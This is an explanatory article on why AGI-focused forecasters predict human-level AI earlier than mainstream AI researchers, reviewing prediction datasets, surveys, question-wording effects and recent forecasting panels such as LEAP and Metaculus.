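# The gap in AI timelines between AGI-focused forecasters and mainstream AI researchers

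## The groups and the first comparison of their public predictions

People who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, have usually expected it sooner than AI researchers at large. In one early collection of public predictions, the median date for human-level AI among statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This 18-year gap is based on statements from 29 people.

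In AI forecasting, a timeline is a prediction of when human-level AI will arrive. A timeline is short if the predicted date is near and long if it is far off. A person's median date is the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving. A group's median date is the middle one of its members' median dates, with half of them earlier and half later.

The two medians come from the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. The project's staff sorted the predictors into four groups: AGI researchers, AI researchers, futurists and others. AGI researchers study general intelligence itself or try to build it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes them as a small minority of the field in the early 2010s, when most AI researchers worked on specific scientific and engineering problems and treated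 general AI as a distant guiding idea. The label "AI researchers" covers that majority. Futurists write and speak about the long-run direction of technology, and "others" are everyone else who had publicly predicted a date.

Forecasts are hard to compare unless they refer to the same milestone. In the public predictions, human-level AI meant roughly a machine with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. In their survey, Müller and Bostrom instead asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They coined the term partly because phrases like "artificial general intelligence" were already associated with particular groups and opinions. The choice of milestone can change the predicted date considerably. Attendees of a 2009 AGI conference gave a median of 2030 for a machine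 that passes a third-grade exam, 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research. That 15-year range within a single group is nearly as wide as the gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field.

### The 95 predictions and the expert column

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a collection of predictions about AI when it was still called the Singularity Institute. Two contractors, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*.

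People had phrased their predictions in many different ways, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so "between 2030 and 2050" became 2040. If someone named a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and if an entry summarized several experts, he used the median expert's. Some people had dated only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one. He left those dates uncorrected because the list held about as many of one kind as the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which might mean a range or an end point. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could come out 50 years apart under this method, though the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

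The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years between one prediction and another. To the extent that they clustered, they fell 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The two distributions looked almost identical, and both resembled the distribution of 15 older predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no such thing as an expert on AI timelines.

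They had theoretical reasons to expect this. Research on expert judgement finds that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and nobody who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets any feedback. If the finding had held, there would be little point in asking whether AGI researchers or mainstream researchers deserve more weight, because neither group would know more about timelines than a journalist.

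That comparison did not hold. Katja Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that it came from a misread spreadsheet. She had noticed that the public data have no column for whether a person is an expert. They have eight columns for how the person arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument, or "expert authority". That last label appears to cover both experts who state an intuition without further reasons and non-experts who rely on what experts think.

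Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read the label "expert authority" as "is an expert". The counts match exactly, with 62 entries that have the label and 33 that lack it, and no other column could plausibly have been used. Sotala himself suggested that this must have happened, and both agree that the finding rests on an error.

Under that reading, an expert who gives an argument is counted as a non-expert. Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who both work on general AI, were counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a magazine journalist, was counted as an expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec appear in both groups because the collection holds several predictions from each of them and they gave reasons for only some of them. Since the groups share these people, it is not very surprising that their predictions agree.

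Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries among the 95, with another 30 doubtful for other reasons, so the label tracks expertise to some degree, but too loosely to support a claim that experts know nothing special. The two authors' comparison was closer to one between predictions with stated reasons and predictions without them. Grace thought the similarity there unremarkable, since Kurzweil would give much the same date whether or not he mentioned hardware trends.

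The paper's other findings do not depend on the column. The predictions disagree by decades regardless of who made them, and 34 of the 95 put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected lifespan. AI Impacts later confirmed this with a different test, finding essentially no correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait (r = -0.017). The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions whose dates had come by 2012 could have failed, which excludes the long timelines of earlier decades.

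### Sorting the predictors properly

AI Impacts rebuilt the dataset before comparing groups. It removed duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and survey results that the collection had recorded as single predictions. It then dropped some data that the original search had gathered in a biased way and added a few predictions its staff knew of, which left 65 entries.

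They then replaced Armstrong's single year with two. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year at which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, whereas "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only a maximum improbable year, 2080.

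*2025 in AI predictions* collects recent examples of both kinds of statement. Elon Musk expects digital superintelligence in 2025 or, if not, in 2026, which would give a minimum probable year of 2026. The entrepreneur Bindu Reddy says AGI that automates work is "at least 18 months away", which gives no minimum probable year.

The minimum probable year is known to skew late. Someone who privately expects AI by 2020, but answers yes when an interviewer asks whether it will arrive by 2060, is recorded as 2060. The dates are therefore upper limits on when people expected AI, and the true median dates would be somewhat earlier.

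Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, explains that a colleague quickly sorted the people into groups, mostly from his own knowledge of the fields, with some web searches. He did not think he had looked at the predicted dates first, though he probably knew some of them already. The table shows the medians reported in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* beside shares that Armstrong calculated for Grace's 2016 correction, once he could use the new groups.

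| Group | People, since 2000 | Median minimum probable year, since 2000 | Share predicting AI 10–25 years ahead | Share predicting AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

About 85% of the AGI researchers (11 of 13) gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. Grace concluded that because "expert predictions" of AI usually come from some mixture of AGI and AI researchers, the mixture alone can move the median by around two decades.

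The gap is also much wider among late predictions than early ones. According to AI Impacts, the earliest predictions from AGI researchers and AI researchers were only about five years apart, while the latest differed by 60 years or more. Some AI researchers expected human-level AI about as soon as anyone did, but the AGI group had few people who thought it was very far off. This pattern would arise if such people seldom choose to work on AGI.

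The groups are very small. Adding or removing one AGI researcher would shift that group's shares by about eight percentage points, and six futurists and six others are too few to support strong conclusions. The division between futurists and others is also suspect. Grace wondered whether her colleague classified people as futurists partly because they sounded confident about futuristic technology. If so, the classification would produce some of the difference between the two groups.

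The groups' predictions may also differ partly because they were made at different times. The statements span at least 12 years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers tended to make theirs earlier. A forecast of "30 years from now" means 2031 if made in 2001 and 2042 if made in 2012. Among predictions from before 2000, the median was 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists, at least partly because the AI researchers made theirs much earlier.

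Armstrong's shares avoid this problem because they count years from the date of each statement. They seem to include some older predictions (27% is not a whole number of people out of 16), but the AGI researchers still gave shorter timelines, with twice the AI researchers' share in the 10-to-25-year band. Differences in when the predictions were made therefore cannot fully explain the gap. Armstrong added that every group except "others" favoured that band over other dates, though the AI researchers' preference for it was fairly mild.

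The sample was also narrow. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who had gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one interview series in 2011 and 2012. He and the institute had commissioned the original collection, according to *AI timeline prediction data*, the post that released it. He suspected that searchers with other social connections, for example in the machine learning community, might have found a rather different set of forecasts.

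### Who volunteers a prediction

Everyone in the collection had some reason to make a public prediction, and those reasons may favour short timelines. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists five ways this can happen.

People tend to say what they think others don't already believe, so public statements overrepresent unusual views. This could favour very long timelines as well as very short ones. The near future also worries people more, which gives those who expect human-level AI in ten years a reason to write books about it and publishers a reason to print them. People who expect it in a hundred years will probably write about it less.

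The way collectors record predictions can also skew the data. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. In another case, members of a group said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors kept only the "within 70 years" answers, which produces estimates of 70 years almost regardless of what the group as a whole believed.

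AI Impacts tried to correct errors of that sort, but it can't correct a subtler version. Suppose ten authors write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest will have no reason to, so people collecting predictions won't learn their dates. The fifth bias is that people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it and become its experts.

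Surveys should suffer less from most of this. Answering is cheap and usually anonymous, people mostly agree to take part before they see the question, and a much larger fraction of those asked will reply than would ever volunteer a forecast in public. (The fifth bias is the exception, because a survey of a field still reaches only the people who joined it.)

To see how much difference this makes, AI Impacts compared seven survey medians with the median predictions of roughly similar people in the dataset. Three survey medians were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one was two years earlier, and three fell within the expected range. AI Impacts described the difference as "on the order of a decade" on one page and as less than a decade on another.

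Even that is uncertain, because the 23-year difference assumes a median of 2062 for "others", but the same page elsewhere gives that group's median as 2101, which would make the survey 16 years earlier than the statements. On the other hand, the statements record upper limits while surveys often record true medians, which would hide part of any real bias. A modest bias toward early dates seems likely on general grounds, but its size is unknown.

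This kind of bias does not obviously explain the gap between the groups, because the AGI researchers and the AI researchers in the collection had all volunteered their predictions. It may even have made the gap look smaller, because AGI researchers talk about AGI as part of their job, while a mainstream researcher who raised the subject in public at that time was probably more interested in it than most colleagues were.

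The contrast between people who volunteered predictions and people who only answered a question is sharpest in the early decades of AI. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser checked the sources and found that later accounts somewhat exaggerate the early predictions. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* reported that Minsky promised average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied having said so. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. Still, all six predictions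 from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median across the whole collection.

Now set these beside a poll from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the views of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They had estimated the number of years before a computing system would exhibit "intelligence at adult human level". Donald Michie published the results only as a graph, and later authors have read it in different ways. Müller and Bostrom print the values as percentages, but their figures add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head counts. Stuart Armstrong, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives them as numbers of experts:

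| Years until adult human-level AI | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

Only 27% of the 63 answers put human-level AI within 20 years, and 41% put it more than 50 years away. The median was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was a longer wait than almost any later survey had found, even though people remember the period as wildly overconfident. She also noted that the 63 answers far outnumber the 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the original collection. If the two sets disagree, the famous predictions are therefore the less typical ones.

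The poll has its own weaknesses. It apparently offered only five options, so a person who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that the article says almost nothing about method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. By 1972, researchers could also learn from some years of disappointment that came after Good and Minsky wrote. But the poll counted participants' predictions whether or not they were striking.

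Some doubters spoke publicly but gave no dates, so a collection of predicted dates leaves them out. In 1963, for example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field, wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

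## Surveys of AGI conferences and of mainstream AI researchers

The surveys from around 2010 only partly avoided the bias of volunteered predictions, because most of them polled attendees of a single conference, and several of those conferences were about AGI.

### AGI conferences on their own

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, an AGI conference held in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and seventeen of the 21 did AI research. Later writers usually quote the results for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates for this milestone were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

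Even the most sceptical respondents in this sample gave at least a 10% chance that AI would reach some of the milestones within a few decades. AI Impacts thinks that people who attend such a conference are experts, but are also probably highly selected for expecting short timelines. The milestone was also loosely defined. When some attendees asked which Turing test the question meant, the surveyors told them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute version by trickery. Holding an ordinary conversation for an hour is still much easier than doing most human work, so 2040 isn't quite a date for AGI.

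Goertzel and his co-authors compared their results with a poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where most of the respondents did not work on AGI. The question was how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to counts that Müller and Bostrom later obtained from the organisers, 23 of 123 people chose an answer within 50 years, 50 said more than 50 years, and 50 said never. Goertzel and his colleagues thought the two surveys were broadly consistent, with many informed people in both expecting human-level AI around the middle of the century. That reading is generous, since four in five AI@50 respondents chose a date after 2056 or said never. But simulating every aspect of human intelligence is also far harder than keeping up a conversation for an hour, and nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the people and how much from the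 question.

The Winter Intelligence Conference of 2011 brought together people interested in the impacts of AGI. Thirty-five attendees (41%) answered an anonymous paper survey about "human-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance as 2028, 2050 and 2150. Many of them had also been at AGI-09, yet their 50% date was ten years later than the one from that conference's survey. The median forecast of an AGI-focused group can evidently shift by a decade when the survey, the milestone and part of the audience change.

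### One question for both groups

Comparisons are more reliable when both groups answer the same question. Müller and Bostrom asked both groups the same question in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people to say by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for a machine that can do most human professions.

The survey covered four groups. The AGI group consisted of people who had attended either of two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, most of whom did technical work. TOP100 consisted of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, who were older and more senior than most academics. EETN consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body of published researchers. PT-AI consisted of people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of whom were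 critical of large claims about progress. TOP100 and EETN come closest to mainstream AI researchers.

| Group | Answers (response rate) | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Mean 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 72 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2073 | 2065 |
| PT-AI | 43 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2092 | 2080 |
| TOP100 | 29 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2072 | 2070 |
| EETN | 26 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2097 | 2093 |
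| All | 170 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2081 | 2075 |

The AGI attendees' median 50% date is ten years earlier than that of either mainstream group. This gap is smaller than the 18 years in the public predictions, and it shrinks or reverses in other columns. The 10% dates all fall within four years of each other, and the Greek association's is the earliest. The AGI mean is one year later than the TOP100 mean. Means are a poor guide here, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few distant dates raise the average considerably. They do show that some AGI attendees also had very long timelines.

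AGI attendees also supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%. The median for the whole sample was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' median, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. If Müller and Bostrom had polled only TOP100 and EETN, their headline date would have been about 2050. AI Impacts' table of surveys doesn't show this gap, because its row for TOP100 gives the dates for all respondents together (2022, 2040 and 2075).

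The response rates leave room for doubt about the ten-year gap. The AGI attendees knew Müller and Bostrom, who had hosted their conference, and two-thirds of them replied. Only 10% of the Greek association did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at PT-AI and a lifelong critic of AI, refused because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics declined for the same reasons, the mainstream dates are too early and the true gap is wider. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from TOP100 gave dates earlier than that group's median, which does not support this concern, but two answers are too few to settle the question. The averages also leave out anyone who ticked "never", as seven people did for the 50% date. The paper does not break those seven down by group. If several were in TOP100, leaving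 them out would matter, because that group gave only 29 answers.

The groups disagreed more sharply about the consequences of HLMI and the routes to it than about when it would arrive. The median AGI attendee gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, while the median TOP100 researcher gave 50%. In the AGI group, 46% considered whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's workings into a computer, one of the most promising routes to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did.

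Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 also mixed AGI researchers with others. About half of his 37 respondents worked on AGI, and the median dates across all respondents were 2025, 2035 and 2070. The 50% date, 2035, is the earliest in AI Impacts' table. But Kruel asked about a less capable AI than the other surveys did, one roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and perhaps only unevenly so. His interviews also supplied about a third of the public predictions, so they add little independent evidence.

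### The 2018 conference survey

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee ran the most direct test of the gap, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached random attendees at two large mainstream conferences in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and at the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI) in Prague. They received 119 completed surveys from the Stockholm conferences and 45 from HLAI.

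The questionnaire avoided the term AGI and related terms. Respondents instead estimated when AI could do a given share of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The narrow version of the question allowed many specialised systems to share the work, while the broad version required a single system to do it. For each milestone, respondents gave the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would have been reached.

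To separate the effect of the conference from other differences between the attendees, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast:

log(years) = constant + *b* × HLAI + terms for role, region and gender + error

HLAI equals 1 for someone who attended that conference and 0 for everyone else. Because the equation is in logarithms, attending HLAI multiplies the forecast by exp(*b*). For a single system able to do 99% of human tasks, *b* was -0.774, and exp(-0.774) is 0.46. An HLAI attendee's forecast was therefore about 46% as long as that of a Stockholm attendee with the same type of job, region and gender. If the Stockholm attendee forecast 50 years (2068), the HLAI attendee would forecast about 23 years (2041).

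| Milestone | Median forecast, all respondents | Coefficient for HLAI | HLAI forecasts shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow systems | 10 years | -0.378 | 31% |
| 90% of tasks, narrow systems | 25 years | -0.676 | 49% |
| 90% of tasks, one broad system | 32.5 years | -0.687 | 50% |
| 99% of tasks, narrow systems | 50 years | -0.624 | 46% |
| 99% of tasks, one broad system | 50 years | -0.774 | 54% |

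All the coefficients are negative, and only the first could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.061). The conferences differed least on the nearest milestone. Similarly, Müller and Bostrom's groups nearly agreed on their 10% dates.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, because the span between their 10% and 90% dates was 53% shorter (coefficient -0.758). But halving the time to every date in a forecast also halves that span. In proportion to the length of their forecasts, HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

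The average difference between the two groups is a poor guide to individual forecasts. Conference, role, region and gender together explained about 7.5% of the variation in the (logged) forecasts for the 99% broad system. The rest is disagreement among people who match on all four, so the two groups must overlap heavily, with many ICML attendees having shorter timelines than many HLAI attendees.

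HLAI was also a mixed event, combining the annual AGI conference with one on brain-inspired cognitive architectures and a workshop on joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning. Some of the 45 respondents may have had no special interest in AGI, and a sample without them might have shown a larger gap. A smaller problem is that the printed completion rates, 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for Stockholm, do not match the counts. With 45 surveys from 120 addresses and 119 from 286, the rates should be 37.5% and 41.6%. By the corrected rates, HLAI attendees were less likely than Stockholm attendees to finish the survey, which removes one reason to suspect that enthusiasts skewed the HLAI results.

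### Published researchers and the wording of the question

Mainstream researchers' timelines, on their own, are usually measured by the surveys that AI Impacts sends to everyone who has recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The 13-year drop came within about 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. These surveys define HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

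These dates are also averaged differently. The team fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year when the mean curve reaches 50%. A few confident people can shift this mean curve more than they could shift a median.

The survey estimate for mainstream researchers is now old. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its results were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still gives 2047 as the researchers' date. Comparing that figure with an AGI forecaster's latest prediction means comparing opinions from different years. The researchers' date moved 13 years earlier between two waves, so the age of the figure could account for much of the difference.

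The 2023 survey also shows how much forecasts depend on the question. Grace and her co-authors randomly assigned some respondents a different milestone, "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast for that was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. The two dates should be close, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Because the questions were assigned randomly, the difference can't come from the kind of people who answered each one.

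Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and those about full automation. Before the full automation question, respondents had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" in the HLMI question does not. Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question.

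A second experiment ran through the whole survey. Half of the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. For HLMI, the first form produced a 50% date 17 years away and the second one 34 years away. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the unprocessed answers, where both effects are easy to see:

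| Milestone | Median answer: years until a 50% chance | Median answer: chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation (full automation) | 70 years | 2% |

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 20 years, while those asked for its probability within 20 years said 30%. In the same survey, the task question gives a 50% date of 2047 and the occupation question gives 2116. Adamczewski argues for combining the two questions, since they seem to describe the same event, and gets 2073.

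Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) measured the second effect in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In late 2019 they polled authors from ICML and NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. People who named a year for a given probability had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave a probability for a given year. In the conference survey, HLAI attendees had timelines 54% shorter than ICML or IJCAI attendees. So the form of the question made about as much difference as belonging to the AGI-focused group.

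Zhang and colleagues also used a substantially easier milestone than AI Impacts, since machines had to outdo the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. This made almost no difference to the 50% date, which was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey when they reanalysed it by the same method. Asking about occupations instead of tasks, however, added decades.

Differences in question format and definitions affect any comparison between separate surveys of AGI enthusiasts and mainstream researchers. Respondents to the surveys from 2009 to 2013 all named years for given probabilities, which tends to produce early dates. AI Impacts combines answers of this kind with estimates of the probability by given years. Part of the gap between the AGI conference attendees' 50% date of 2040 and the 2061 date from the 2016 survey must come from this difference, and part from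 the 2016 survey's stricter definition. When mainstream researchers named years in 2023, their 50% date for the harder milestone was also 2040, the same date AGI attendees gave in 2012, though both groups could be wrong.

### People outside the field

A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh found that non-experts expected HLMI sooner than experts did, which suggests that closeness to AGI doesn't shorten timelines at every distance. Walsh put the same question to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an online article about Libratus, a program that had beaten professional poker players. The two expert groups' median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 and 2065, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary, while the readers' was 2039. The readers' date for a 90% chance was 2060, earlier than either expert group's date for a 50% chance.

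The readers chose to click on a story about an AI triumph and then to answer a survey, so their answers are not a reliable guide to public opinion. They resemble AGI conference attendees more in their interest in AI than in their knowledge of it, yet the date they gave is almost identical. This suggests that interest in AI can accompany short timelines even without special expertise.

Other outsiders have given later dates. In a 2005 survey, 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, few of whom worked in AI, gave a median of 2085 for machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, with American adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Here the people closest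 to the technology expected it soonest, but the survey has no sample of AI researchers outside the company, so it can't show where they would fall between the two groups.

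## Forecasting panels since 2022 and how the forecasts have fared

Since 2022, surveys about AGI have also included people whose main qualification is a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, mostly geopolitics. These include superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament or did very well on a public site run by the company Good Judgment. The newer panels also answered short-range questions, and enough of these have resolved to compare the forecasts with what happened.

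### One definition, very different dates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters in the tournament was a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. Their definition of AGI came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and has four conditions, including general robotic skills. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's small sample of AI experts expected faster progress than its 80 or so superforecasters.

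Two other groups have forecast AGI under the same definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had engaged much more deeply with AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. On Metaculus, where nearly 2,000 people have answered, the combined forecast in February 2026 was a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Since all the groups used the same definition, it can't explain the gap of almost twenty years between their earliest and latest 25% dates.

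Some of that difference is due to timing. Samotsvety's own dates were considerably later in 2022 than in 2023, and the Metaculus median was 50 years away as recently as 2020, although it moved later by two years in the year to February 2026. 80,000 Hours also thinks that both groups attract people who are unusually interested in AI, which the tournament's superforecasters mostly were not.

### LEAP's AGI question

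The Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since mid-2025. Its 339 experts are a broader group than mainstream AI researchers and include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Profession seems to make little difference to their forecasts. In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found a significant difference in 32 of them (8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%.

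In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast AGI. The definition, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, is a commercial AI system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
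- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, on that assumption, gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80% and, on the same assumption, gave a 50% chance by 2047.

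The 2050 date is easy to misread as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. It leaves out the 20% chance that panellists never reach agreement this century. To include it, multiply the conditional probability by 0.8:

P(agreement by year *t*) = 0.8 × P(agreement by year *t*, given agreement before 2100)

The left side equals 50% when the conditional probability is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, and the experts' dates for those probabilities are 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation gives 2057 or 2058. If superforecasters' answers are spread out like the experts', their date moves from 2047 to about 2054. These dates are approximate because the median probability and the median dates may come from different people.

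The answer also depends on when people agree that AGI has arrived. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. The Institute words questions this way so that someone can eventually score them.

The same device drew criticism in an earlier wave, when panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The post also argues that many respondents probably misread the question, which was long and complicated.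 The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings stand. The objection about vote shares is correct, but it applies less strongly to the AGI question, where panellists only had to predict when a majority would agree.

In LEAP's first three waves, superforecasters predicted less progress than AI experts on 26% of the relevant forecasts and more on only 4%, with no clear difference on the rest. By Wave 8, however, their AGI dates were slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' date.

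### The groups with the shortest timelines

People who follow AGI closely still give much earlier dates. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people for its AI 2025 survey, mainly through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Respondents chose to take part, and their views may have influenced that choice.

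The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its forecasters give dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts Daniel Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's at mid-2030. The second-quarter update shortened their timelines slightly and made explicit that the forecasts assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasters expect their closest equivalent to AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, to come after the Automated Coder.

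| Forecasters | Time of forecast | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | About 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | About 2054 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2033 |
| AI 2025 respondents | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |

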